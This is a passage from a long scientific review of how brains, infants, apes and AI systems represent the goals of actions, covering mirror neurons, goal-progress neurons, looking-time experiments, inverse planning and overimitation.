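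The researchers could predict hand movements from the neurons' activity, and the activity from the movements, both when the monkey acted and when it watched. A model fitted to watching also worked on the monkey's own actions, and its predictions still distinguished the grips, but a model fitted to acting failed on watching. The researchers suggest that activity during acting has components that are missing when the monkey only watches.

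This sensitivity to movement also appears in neurons that fire only during the monkey's own actions. When the monkeys acted, firing was related to how long the movement took in 94% of these neurons and 93% of mirror neurons.

The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in the experiment. Each object always went with the same grip, so a neuron that seems to encode the grip might encode the object. This is less likely because, during watching, the activity did not distinguish the four cases while the object was only on view. The researchers also recorded neurons and movements in separate sessions, so they could not check whether an unusual movement came with unusual firing on the same trial.

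All four grips also served the same purpose, so the results show that premotor activity carries information about movement but don't rule out that it carries information about goals too. Chatzimichail and colleagues report that Bonini's group had found that 70.9% of neurons in the ventral premotor cortex were selective for grip, while only 12.8% encoded the goal alone.

Mirror neurons respond to other people's actions, and the firing of many depends on what those actions lead to. In a minority of them, at some moments, the code for a seen action is the same as for a performed one. That is too little to support the original claim that a monkey generally understands a grasp by representing it as its own. A more modest claim, that these neurons help a monkey follow whether someone else's action is going as expected, fits the recordings better. How infants and apes interpret other people's actions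 is a question for behavioural experiments.

### Progress towards a reward

An agent in the middle of a routine also has to keep track of how far it has got. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, studied this in mice that had to visit four places in a fixed order within a three-by-three maze. A mouse found water at place a, then at b, c and d, and then at a again. In each new task the four places changed, but the mouse still had to visit them in a repeating loop.

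The 13 mice practised the first ten tasks for as long as they needed, averaging 335 loops per task. Later they faced three new tasks a day and completed only about 35 loops of each. With experience, they learned that each task was a loop. On the first round of a new task, a mouse that has just found the fourth reward has never travelled from d to a. But experienced mice took the shortest route back to a more often than chance would predict, and more often after the fourth reward than after the second or third, when going back would have been premature. Mice on their early tasks did not show this pattern.

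The team recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven experienced mice and found that 74% of the neurons were tuned to *goal progress*, the fraction of the way the mouse had come from one reward to the next. Some fired just after a reward, others about halfway to the next, and others just before it.

Tuning to progress differs from tuning to distance or time. Suppose one journey between rewards takes two steps and another takes four. A neuron that encodes distance might fire after one step on both journeys, whereas a neuron tuned to the halfway point fires after one step on the short journey and two on the long one. The neurons in the mice stretched and compressed their firing in this way to fit the length of the journey, and most kept the same preferred stage of progress across tasks with rewards in different places.

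If a mouse runs fastest in the middle of each journey, a speed-sensitive neuron could look like a halfway neuron. The researchers therefore checked whether speed, acceleration, elapsed time or physical distance could explain the tuning, and none did. The check covered simple relations, in which a neuron's firing rises or falls steadily as one of these quantities increases. It would be harder to rule out a neuron that responds only to, for example, moderate speeds.

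### Fitting a new task to an old structure

Many neurons were also tuned to one part of the loop, firing, for example, on the way from b to c but not on the other three journeys. When the task changed, these neurons kept their preferred stage of progress, but only 24% still fired in the same part of the loop, close to the 25% expected by chance. When the mice later returned to the same task, 78% fired in the same part as before.

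This seems to count against the idea that the mice had a general map of the loop, because a neuron for "second journey" should fire on the second journey of every task. El-Gaby and colleagues propose that each of these neurons fires a fixed number of stages after a particular step in the mouse's behaviour. For example, one neuron might fire two and a half rewards after the mouse finds water in the top left corner. If that corner is place a in one task and place c in the next, the neuron will fire at a different point in the loop, but still two and a half rewards after the corner.

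Neurons tied to the same step would then form a kind of ring. Finding water in the corner starts activity at one point of the ring, and each further reward moves it a quarter of the way round. After four rewards the activity is back where it began, which indicates that the corner is due again. Each of the four places has its own ring, so the mouse can store a new sequence by visiting each place once. It doesn't need to form new connections between neurons, because the rings already formed during its long experience of loops of four.

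If the proposal is right, neurons tied to the same step should shift together when the task changes, while neurons tied to different steps may shift differently. This is consistent with the recordings, in which neurons fell into groups that shifted together, even though only about 29% of pairs kept their relative positions in a new task, slightly more than the 25% expected by chance.

Goal-progress neurons are hard to classify as encoding either outcomes or movements. Their firing does not depend on the route or the turns, so they do not encode particular movements. But every reward was a drop of water, so the recordings cannot show whether the neurons encode which outcome the mouse expects or only its progress toward a reward. To find out, experimenters could use two different drinks and let the mouse drink its fill of one before the test.

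The results do not settle the argument about coffee making either. Cooper and Shallice would expect a system organised around goals to show activity that follows progress across many routes. But El-Gaby and colleagues point out that recurrent networks can also store the details of a new task in their activity, once training on earlier tasks has shaped how that activity unfolds. A network without built-in goals might therefore develop goal-progress units through learning.

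### Encoding something and causing it

These recordings do not show that the brain uses the information. For that, researchers have to intervene.

Rozzi and Coudé describe experiments that temporarily silenced either F5 or the parietal area AIP, which sends F5 information about the shapes of objects. The monkeys could no longer shape their hands properly while reaching for an object, but they grasped it correctly once they touched it, so they could still move their fingers. Both areas are evidently needed to turn the sight of an object into a suitable grip. This is good evidence that the brain uses the information about grips in F5, but it doesn't show that the brain uses the information about goals there.

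The best causal evidence on mirror neurons comes from an experiment by Ninomiya and colleagues (2020), which Pomper and colleagues describe. Monkeys with damage to the F5 neurons that project to the medial prefrontal cortex were worse at detecting when another individual had made a wrong choice. F5 therefore seems to contribute to following what others do. However, the damage was not limited to mirror neurons, and noticing a wrong choice is a more specific ability than understanding an action.

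The evidence for goal progress is less direct. El-Gaby's team recorded mostly from the prelimbic cortex, where damage makes rats ignore outcome devaluation. But the damage removes everything the region does, so it cannot show that losing the progress signal causes this effect.

A brain region can also carry information about an action without being needed for it. In July 2026, neuroscientists reported that the medial prefrontal cortex encodes avoidance actions, which an animal takes to escape something unpleasant before it happens, but is not needed to produce them. This activity might be a copy of another region's command, which the brain might use to learn from the result or notice mistakes. The activity might also help produce the action in a healthy brain, and other regions might take over when it is missing, as partly happens in rats with a damaged hippocampus.

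Researchers cannot easily distinguish these possibilities by silencing a region, because the behaviour survives in all of them. They would learn more by changing what the activity represents. If they could shift a mouse's goal-progress neurons from the pattern for "halfway" to the pattern for "almost there", the mouse should start looking for water too soon if it relies on those neurons. If it walked on as before, it would be using something else to track its progress.

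## Seeing goals in the actions of others

Someone who watches an action can also describe it in two ways. If a hand grasps a teddy bear on the left side of a table, the onlooker can see it as getting the bear or as moving to the left side. Mirror neuron firing carries some information about both, but it does not show what the onlooker expects to happen next. Psychologists have studied such expectations mostly in infants, who cannot say what they think but tend to look longer at events they find new or surprising.

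### The old toy in a new place

Like a cross maze, the standard experiment separates an action's goal from its movement, but it tests observers rather than the one acting. In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, Woodward (1998) had infants watch an actor repeatedly reach for and grasp one of two toys until the infants lost interest, which psychologists call *habituation*. Woodward then swapped the toys. In some test trials the hand followed its old path to the other toy, and in others it followed a new path to the old toy. Infants should look longer at the new path if they had encoded the movement, and longer at the reach for the other toy if they had encoded the original toy as the goal.

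Nine-month-olds and six-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the other toy, and five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of the actor's arm touched the toy, and six-month-olds did not show it when an object with finger-like parts grasped the toy. These controls matter because the object drew attention to one toy much as the arm did.

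The differences in looking time can be small. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, ran a version in which an animated fish swam to a duck or a turtle. Nine-month-olds looked for an average of 9.57 seconds when the fish went to the new goal and 7.30 seconds when it went to the old goal by a new path. So the effect doesn't require an agent with hands. The fish moved by itself, which may have been enough for the infants to treat it as an agent.

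Infants who pass Woodward's test do not necessarily understand goals, just as rats that head east have not necessarily learned a place. *Goals and Targets* (Butterfill, 2021) distinguishes the *target* of an action, such as the bear, from its goal, such as grasping the bear. An infant could pass the test by linking the hand to the bear, without distinguishing grasping it from pushing it away. An experiment by Behne and colleagues (2005) comes closer to testing whether infants distinguish goals as well as targets. An adult held out a ball to an infant and then either dropped it, apparently by accident, or pulled it back to tease. The target was the same in both cases, but nine-month-olds reacted differently, for example by banging more after the accident. Six-month-olds did not distinguish the two.

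Infants also notice how a person acts. In an experiment by Loucks and Sommerville (2012), ten-month-olds looked longer when an actor changed grip, even if they couldn't yet use a precise grip themselves. Only the infants who could use a precise grip also reacted when the new grip no longer suited the task. An infant who looks longer at a new goal may therefore have encoded the movement too.

### Efficient means to an outcome

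Woodward's infants saw which toy the hand took, but it is harder to work out what an agent will do when its circumstances change. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether infants can do this, using simple animations. A small ball repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the small ball made its familiar jump than when it went straight to the larger one, even though they had never seen it take the straight path before.

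The experiment included a control group to test whether infants simply find jumping more interesting once the screen is empty. For this group, the barrier had never stood in the way, so the ball had been jumping for no reason from the start. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test.

In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) explain such findings with the *principle of rational action*, which is the infant's assumption that actions bring about goal states by the most efficient means available. The principle connects the action, the goal and the physical circumstances. An infant who sees a jump and a barrier can work out that the goal is to reach the other ball. If the goal is the same but there is no barrier, the infant can predict a straight path.

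The infant can do all of this without thinking about what the ball thinks. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) compares two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of the chicken's mind. Csibra and Gergely propose that infants begin with explanations of the first kind. Children later add beliefs and desires, which they need to explain the actions of someone who is mistaken. For example, opening an empty tin is an inefficient way to get a biscuit, but it makes sense if the person believes there are biscuits inside.

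Csibra and Gergely acknowledged that they could not rule out the possibility that the infants attributed a desire to the ball. They suggested testing autistic children, who often have difficulty with tasks about other people's beliefs. If recognizing goals depends on attributing mental states, these children should also have trouble with the jumping ball, but Csibra and Gergely expected them to pass.

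*Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) later found that infants half the age of the original participants also expect agents to act efficiently. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, infants who had not seen an agent choose between two objects still expected it to keep pursuing the same object after new ones appeared, provided its earlier action had been an efficient way of reaching that object.

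Dance and ritual are hard cases for the principle. If movements are an inefficient way to reach an outcome, that is evidence that the outcome is not the goal (Schachner and Carey, 2013). Someone who crosses a room in spins and small leaps is probably not just trying to get across. Schachner and Carey propose that when observers cannot find an outside outcome that explains such movements, they take the movements themselves to be the goal. A description of how the person moves is then also a description of the goal.

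### What effort shows about value

The efficiency principle predicts how an agent will pursue a given goal, but not which of two goals it will choose. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants can work this out from effort. They assumed that an agent picks the action with the highest utility U, which is the reward R of the goal minus the cost C of reaching it:

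U = R − C

Suppose an agent climbs a hill to reach a triangle, which takes 3 units of effort, but won't climb it to reach a square. The agent must value the triangle at more than 3 units of effort and the square at less than 3. If both are later the same distance away on flat ground, the agent should go to the triangle.

The infants first watched an animated agent jump a low barrier but refuse a medium one to reach one character. To reach the other character, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. The agent reached and refused each character equally often, and every jump took the same time. In the test, both characters stood on level ground at equal distances from the agent, which approached one of them.

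Higher barriers also required longer and faster jumps, so a second experiment used ramps of different steepness. Infants might still have learned only that agents climb higher for what they like, so a third experiment replaced the ramps with gaps of different widths.

| What made the action costly | Infants | Mean looking time, agent chooses the character it had worked less for | Mean looking time, agent chooses the character it had worked more for |
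|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

All three differences were statistically significant, with a combined standardised effect of 0.42. No single visible feature, such as height or distance, explains all three, so the infants seem to have used something more general, like effort. They could not yet jump gaps themselves, but they may have learned about effort by lifting their arms or by watching other people.

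### Learning from one's own actions

Infants might instead understand an action by drawing on their own ability to perform it. Much of the evidence comes from where they look while watching an action. Adults who watch someone stack blocks look at the next block before the hand reaches it, just as they do when stacking blocks themselves. As Butterfill recounts, Kanakogi and Itakura (2011) found that infants who cannot yet reach generally do not look ahead like this, while infants who can reach look ahead when they watch a hand but not when they watch a mechanical claw.

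Such correlations could reflect age or general development, so other researchers changed what infants could do. Sommerville and colleagues (2005) gave three-month-olds "sticky mittens", which pick up toys on contact, and ran Woodward's test. Only the infants who had played with the mittens before the test looked longer at a change of goal. Seeing many successful pick-ups while they played could also have produced this result, but later studies found that watching someone else perform a new action did not have the same effect as performing it.

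Taking an ability away for a few minutes is a more direct test. In *Exploring 12‐Month‐Old Infants' Processing of Other People's Manual Actions*, Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) had 48 infants watch an adult reach towards a large and a small object, with the hand shaped to grasp one of them. The infants either had their hands free or had their fingers held in a posture that prevented them from forming a grip. The constraint reduced looking at the object that matched the adult's grip, especially in infants with better fine motor skills. The motor system therefore seems to affect how infants process a grasp. But the infants' skills were reported by their parents, and the experiment measured attention to the object that fitted the grip. Infants could pay less attention to that object and still keep track of the goal.

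The evidence from adults is stronger. Sinigaglia and Butterfill describe a study of people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, who had to identify actions from their sounds. Those with impaired hand movements had trouble recognising hand actions such as cutting paper, and those with impaired mouth movements had trouble recognising mouth actions such as drinking through a straw. Neither group had a general problem recognising sounds.

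Motor experience can't be necessary for all goal attribution, however, since infants attribute goals to fish, balls and boxes. Brain recordings in *Goal representation in the infant brain* also showed that infants encode the goals of actions they cannot perform. Even the failure of three-month-olds in Woodward's test may have another explanation. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues (2023) found that three-month-olds who could not yet reach could learn either that a person was reaching for an object or that the person was reaching for a place. A hand that always goes to the bear on the left could be reaching for the bear or for the place. Infants who do not know which is the goal have no reason to look longer when the object changes than when the place changes.

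On this view, the mittens may help by showing infants that reaches are usually for objects. In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2022) say the two sets of findings only seem to contradict each other, because infants without training also succeed under some conditions. The motor account is most convincing when it explains how people follow familiar actions quickly and in detail, but the efficiency principle better explains how infants interpret an agent whose body is unlike their own.

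### How far to trust looking times

Infants may also look longer at whatever differs most from what they have been watching. This cannot explain the results with the jumping ball, because the jump was the familiar event. It is harder to rule out in Woodward's test, where both events are new in some respect. In a later review, Woodward argued that repeated contact between a hand and a toy does not readily explain the results, because infants respond differently to similar events depending on whether the agent seems animate and its action seems directed at a goal.

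Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) examined the problem in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 76 published and unpublished studies. Visual novelty and the unexpectedness of an event independently affected how long infants looked. Each experiment therefore has to control for low-level perception, although it does not account for all the results.

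Other measures have given less consistent results. Daum and colleagues hid the middle of the fish's route and recorded where infants looked before it reappeared. Nine-month-olds looked longer at a new goal, but the same infants did not look ahead to the old goal in its new place. If anything, they looked towards the old location. The two measures agreed only in children over three. This may be because looking ahead requires a quick guess from incomplete information, while infants who look at a finished action have seen all of it. The gaze result is also less secure, because the researchers could use only the first test trial and had to exclude 19 of the 43 infants.

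A large replication suggests that anticipatory looking is an unreliable measure even in older children. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 two-year-olds with the original films. The study was about false beliefs, but even when the children did not need to consider the agent's beliefs, only about half looked to the right place. In *The pupil collaboration* (2023), seven teams analysed the widening of infants' pupils in a version of Woodward's test. Two teams found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about the pattern. The case for early goal attribution therefore rests mainly on looking times.

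### Great apes

Apes anticipated the goal of an action in at least one experiment. Kano and Call (2014) showed 22 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a film of a hand grasping one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the hand stopped halfway between them. The apes looked to the object that the hand had grasped before, rather than to the place where that object had been. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, the apes made no prediction. The three species did not differ.

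There is much less looking-time evidence on efficiency in apes. Uller (2004) showed four infant chimpanzees animations like those with the jumping ball and found that they responded much as human infants do. Call and colleagues (2004) also found that chimpanzees left sooner when a person was unwilling to give them food than when the person was unable to, for example through clumsiness. The chimpanzees may have reacted to learned differences in how teasing and clumsy people move, without working out a goal. But this would not explain the results with the film of the hand, in which the apes had to predict the next movement after the objects had changed places. Goal-level prediction therefore does not seem to depend on human language or culture.

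### Inverse planning

The efficiency principle doesn't specify how sure an observer should be about someone's goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) made the principle precise in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Planning means working out which actions would achieve a goal. Their model of an observer reverses this by working out which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan.

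The probability that an agent has a certain goal and also performs certain actions can be written in two ways:

P(goal | actions) × P(actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(actions) is the same whichever goal the observer is considering, so

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), the *prior*, is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. P(actions | goal), the *likelihood*, comes from a model of how someone with that goal would plan. The model usually assumes that agents prefer shorter routes but don't always take them. If n is the total number of steps to the goal after making a particular move first, the probability of that move is

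P(move | goal) = exp(−βn) / Σ exp(−βn′)

where the sum covers all the moves available from that square. When β is 0 the agent moves at random, and when β is large it almost always takes a shortest route.

In a simple example, a walker starts in the bottom left corner of a courtyard of three by three paving stones and can step north or east. A kiosk is in the bottom right corner, two steps away, and a bench is in the top right corner, four steps away. The observer considers the kiosk and the bench equally likely to be the walker's goal and sets β to 1.

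The walker steps north. If the walker is going to the bench, the trip takes four steps whether the first is north or east, so the likelihood of stepping north is 0.5. If the walker is going to the kiosk, stepping north makes the trip four steps long instead of two, so the likelihood is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or about 0.12. The probability that the walker is going to the bench is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), or about 0.81.

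| What the observer sees | Likelihood if going to the kiosk | Likelihood if going to the bench | Resulting probability of the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step north | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Two steps north | 0.008 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| One step east | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| One step north, with a wall blocking the way east | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last row corresponds to the barrier in the infant experiment. A step north is strong evidence that the walker is going to the bench if the walker could have gone east, but it is no evidence if a wall left no choice. The inference also depends on the prior. If nine out of ten walkers go to the kiosk, one step north raises the probability that this walker is going to the bench from 0.10 to only 0.32, and a second step raises it to 0.77.

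Baker and his colleagues found that versions of this model predicted people's judgements about animated agents moving through simple mazes well. Nakahashi and colleagues extended it to sequences of subgoals in their warehouse study. Across 22 jobs with eight routes each, the model's inferences about which items were subgoals correlated with people's judgements at 0.97. The correlation was only 0.64 for a version that analysed each route separately, and 0.50 for a rule that listed every item a worker had passed and could have collected. People evidently combine evidence across routes, as the full model does.

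Liu and colleagues applied the same inversion to costs and rewards. Of the models they compared, only one with general variables for both cost and reward could account for their own results and those of earlier infant studies, including Woodward's and the one with the jumping ball. This is weaker support than the warehouse result, because looking times mainly indicate which of two events surprised infants more, and several models may predict the same order.

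A close fit also does not show which computation people use, and they may not calculate probabilities for every possible goal. Sinigaglia and Butterfill suggest that an observer's motor system represents a likely outcome and generates expectations about the movements that would lead to it. If the observed movements do not match these expectations, the representation weakens. For familiar actions, the observer could reach roughly the same answers as inverse planning while considering very few goals.

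### Giving the tests to machines

Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues (2021) turned the infant experiments into a test for AI systems, the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark*. A system can first train on simpler animations. In the test, it watches short animations of an agent moving around a grid, followed by two possible endings, one of which would surprise an observer who understood the agent's goal. The system passes an item if it rates that ending as less expected, so guessing gives 50%. The tasks include testing whether the system expects an agent to pursue the same object in a new place, to take an efficient route, and to remove an obstacle only when it is in the way.

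Stojnić and colleagues (2023) directly compared infants with the neural networks from the original study. They showed the animations to 11-month-olds, who expected agents to go to objects rather than locations and to move efficiently. The networks did not show the same pattern of expectations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2022) reported near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks with a Bayesian program based on inverse planning. They built in the assumption that agents pursue goals more or less efficiently, and the program learned each agent's preferences and efficiency from the animations. That assumption is evidently enough to solve most of the benchmark, but the result doesn't show how a system could acquire it. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) instead trained a network on examples, and it outperformed earlier networks on three of the five tasks. All of these systems are far less capable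 than the leading general-purpose models of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

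## Copying the result or copying the movements

Looking times show what infants expect someone else to do. Once children can try an action themselves, researchers can also see which parts of it they copy. *Emulation* means copying the result of someone's action by one's own means, and *imitation* means copying the movements or steps. Someone who has watched a neighbour tap a jar lid three times and then twist it off would be emulating if they just twisted the lid, and imitating if they tapped it three times first.

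Whether the observer copies the neighbour's taps is evidence of how they represented the action. An observer who leaves out the taps may remember them but see no point in them, so emulation doesn't prove that the observer failed to notice the process. Copying the taps is more revealing, because someone who only wants the jar open and knows that tapping does nothing has no reason to tap.

### A box with a useless hole

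In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) included useless steps in a demonstration of how to get a reward from a puzzle box. The demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a rod into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front, pushed the rod into a tube behind the door and pulled out the reward. The box came in an opaque version and a transparent one, which let onlookers see that the rod never reached the tube from above.

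Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 Scottish nursery children aged 41 to 59 months each tried both boxes. They watched three demonstrations before their first attempt at each. The researchers then counted how often the rod went into the useless hole, as a share of all insertions:

| Group | Opaque box (median) | Transparent box (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
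| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees largely dropped the useless steps once they could see inside. Those that began with the transparent box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when the box was opaque, so they seem to have remembered what they had learned. The children copied the useless steps with both boxes.

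The chimpanzees left out steps that did nothing but tended to copy how the demonstrator performed a step that mattered. The front door could lift or slide, and chimpanzees that had seen it lifted chose lifting in a median of 96% of cases, compared with 33% for those that had seen it slide. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* points out that researchers running such experiments usually count which steps participants copy and pay little attention to whether they also copy the form of the movements.

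*Copying results and copying actions* (2005) found a similar difference between the species. Chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results of a demonstration, while children often reproduced the actions.

### The right ear and the wrong hand

Children do not copy everything, however. Bekkering, Wohlschläger and Gattis (2000) had young children copy an adult who touched one ear, either with the hand on the same side or by reaching across the body. When the adult reached across, the children often touched the correct ear with the wrong hand, the one nearer to it. They made this error less often when the adult touched the same ear every time.

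The three psychologists explained this by proposing that children break an action down into goals and reproduce the most important ones first. When the adult might touch either ear, the main goal is to touch the correct one, and the child fails to copy the choice of hand. When the adult only ever touches one ear, the child can treat the use of a particular hand as the goal. Children therefore copy the same reach across the body differently depending on what else the adult might have done.

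A simpler explanation is that young children can keep track of only a limited amount at once. If they always know which ear is next, they can focus more on which hand to use. This limit would produce the same errors even if children did not rank goals.

Children also describe actions differently depending on whether objects are present. According to *The role of context in "overimitation"*, Wakefield and colleagues (2018) asked children aged four to nine what people were doing when they moved a ball into a box or just moved their hands up and down. When there were no objects, the children more often said the movement was the goal, much as adults do when they watch a dance.

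### Switching on a lamp with the forehead

In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff reported that about two-thirds of 14-month-olds who had seen an adult press a lamp with her forehead did the same a week later, even though using a hand would have been far easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) suspected that the infants had considered why the adult used her head.

They repeated the experiment with an adult who had a blanket round her shoulders. Her hands either lay free on the table or held the blanket closed. Király, Csibra and Gergely report in *Beyond rational imitation* that 69% of infants copied the head touch when her hands were free, but only 21% did when she was holding the blanket. The explanation relied on the efficiency principle. An adult whose hands are full has to use her head, but the infant doesn't. If her hands are free, she must have some other reason to use her head, and the infant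 copies her to find out what it is.

Paulus (2012) objected in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?* that to imitate rationally, infants would need to know what other people can do. Even children of two and a half have trouble choosing a tall helper over a short one to get something from a high cupboard. But choosing a helper may be harder than noticing that someone's hands are full.

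Paulus and colleagues (2011) had already offered an explanation based on movement. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean forward, so an adult whose free hands rest on the table makes a movement that matches one the infants can make, and seeing it activates their own motor program. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, describe how Paulus's team separated the two explanations. Infants copied often when the adult held balls but rested her hands on the table. They copied less when her hands were free but up in the air, or when a large button held the blanket closed and her free hands hung underneath it.

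In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied that infants may not understand buttons and may have thought the hidden hands were occupied. This is a reasonable objection to the button condition, but it doesn't explain the results with the balls or the raised hands.

The blanket may also have distracted infants from what the adult was doing. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues first repeated the original experiment in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) and got a similar result, with 71% of infants copying when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. For another group, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played without using her hands. These infants were used to the sight by the time she touched the lamp, and 11 of 15 copied her.

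That result counts against both earlier explanations, because the infants had more opportunity than before to notice that her hands were occupied, and her hands weren't on the table. The evidence that distraction reduces copying is weaker. When the team put red smiley faces beside an adult with free hands, 53% of infants copied her, which was not significantly lower than the original 71%.

Heimann and colleagues found no significant difference in how often children copied the head touch when the adult's hands were visible and when they were covered, either in 30 children tested in a laboratory or in 33 tested at home or in day care. About half of each group copied it, so the children had learned the action. Unlike the adult in the original experiment, the adult did not act out being cold. Only ten of the laboratory children saw her hands uncovered, so the study could have missed a modest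 effect.

The adult's behaviour towards the infant may also matter. Király and colleagues found the original pattern when the adult looked at the infants and spoke to them, but not when the infants watched from a play area while the adult ignored them. Both groups looked at the demonstration for about the same amount of time. The blanket alone doesn't easily explain this difference between the groups.

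When they looked more closely at the infants' movements, they found that all the infants pressed the lamp with their hands first. Of the 28 who then copied the head touch, only three ever used the forehead. Most of the others used the mouth, the nose or a cheek, or just brought their heads close to the lamp. When the adult stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it stayed dark, infants copied her much less often.

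Király and colleagues conclude that the infants adopted a subgoal, touching the lamp with their heads, and achieved it in their own way. On this reading, the best-known example of infant imitation is partly emulation of a subgoal rather than the final goal.

Gergely and Király also came to see that almost no result could have counted against their original explanation, because both copying and not copying were taken as evidence that infants apply the efficiency principle. Brain recordings in *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds* suggest that infants register whether an adult's hands are free when she performs an action with her head, but don't show that infants use this information to decide what to copy.

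### Why copy a step that does nothing?

Unlike the ear-touching children, the children with the transparent box copied parts of the process that contributed nothing to the result. Psychologists call this *overimitation*. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless tool actions even more faithfully than preschool children.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argued that overimitation comes from a mistaken causal belief. In their view, children who see an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically assume that each action is part of how the object works. Children in their experiments often kept copying the useless steps under time pressure, and even after being directly warned not to. If they had only been trying to please the adult, the warning should have stopped them.

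The tool used for a step seems to affect this belief. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* describes an experiment by Frick and colleagues in which the useless step was circling a bottle with a string and the useful one was making a hook from a pipe cleaner. Children copied the useless step less than when the same tool was used for both. Seeing a tool used to get the reward may make everything else done with it look useful.

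But a mistaken belief can't easily explain why adults, who understand boxes better, copy more. Kenward (2012) also found that preschoolers copied steps they had already discovered were unnecessary.

Social conformity could explain that, since people may copy a step they know is useless to fit in or to please whoever showed it to them. Horner and Whiten worried about this because children in their pilot study said that the game was about copying. In the main experiment, the demonstrator therefore told each child to do whatever was necessary and left the room. The children still copied, and they usually put the bolt and door back before calling the demonstrator in, which hid what they had done.

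*Social Learning in the Real-World* used a similar transparent box to test people who did not know they were in an experiment. Both children and adults overimitated, even without social interaction with the person who opened the box. Overimitation therefore does not require a wish to please someone in the room, although people may copy out of a social habit that persists when nobody is watching.

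Social preferences have some influence on what children copy. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied a kind and an unkind model equally at first, but preferred the kind model's method once they knew more than one way to do the task. The children may have begun by copying whatever they saw, and been influenced by their feelings about the model only when they had a choice of methods.

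A third possibility is that children think they are learning a convention. Eating with a fork is harder than eating with the fingers, and a child who dropped every inefficient step would never learn table manners. Király and colleagues propose that when an adult addresses a child and deliberately does something odd with a new object, the child assumes this is the proper way to use the object. On this account, the child can copy the step without believing that it causes anything or caring whether anyone is looking.

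This explains why Kenward's preschoolers copied steps they knew to be unnecessary. It also fits an experiment by Want and Harris (2001), in which three-year-olds left out a useless action after the adult had followed it with "Oops", which marked it as an accident rather than a convention. In the second experiment by Király and colleagues, infants who returned after a week copied the head touch about as often when the adult was absent as when she was present.

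If children are learning conventions, they should also care whose conventions they are. In *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members*, Altınok, Király and Gergely report that 14-month-olds who saw the head touch on video copied it selectively from speakers of their own language. In a follow-up with slightly older infants, the effect appeared again only with video, so it is uncertain how far it extends to ordinary life.

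Of the three explanations, convention covers the most results, partly because almost any useless step could be a convention. Mistaken beliefs probably contribute when a device is hard to understand. An experimenter could test convention against mistaken belief by having children teach someone who is in a hurry and cares only about the reward. A child who thinks the step is needed to get the reward should teach it, while one who thinks it is just the proper way to do it could leave it out.

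### Apes, dogs and different cultures

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that bonobos and orangutans, like chimpanzees, leave out steps they recognise as irrelevant. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, so overimitation probably became common in humans after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos.

The results for dogs are harder to interpret. Many dogs in a study by Johnston and colleagues copied a useless lever action on the first trial, but they used the lever less and less over later trials. Johnston's team took the decline as evidence against overimitation. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* replies that this depends on how overimitation is defined, and that a step that looks useless to the experimenter may not look useless to a dog. A transparent box helps only if the animal understands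 what it sees inside. The same paper cites a study by Flynn and Smith in which time pressure significantly reduced overimitation in people. Human overimitation therefore isn't fixed either, which is somewhat at odds with the persistence that Lyons and his colleagues observed.

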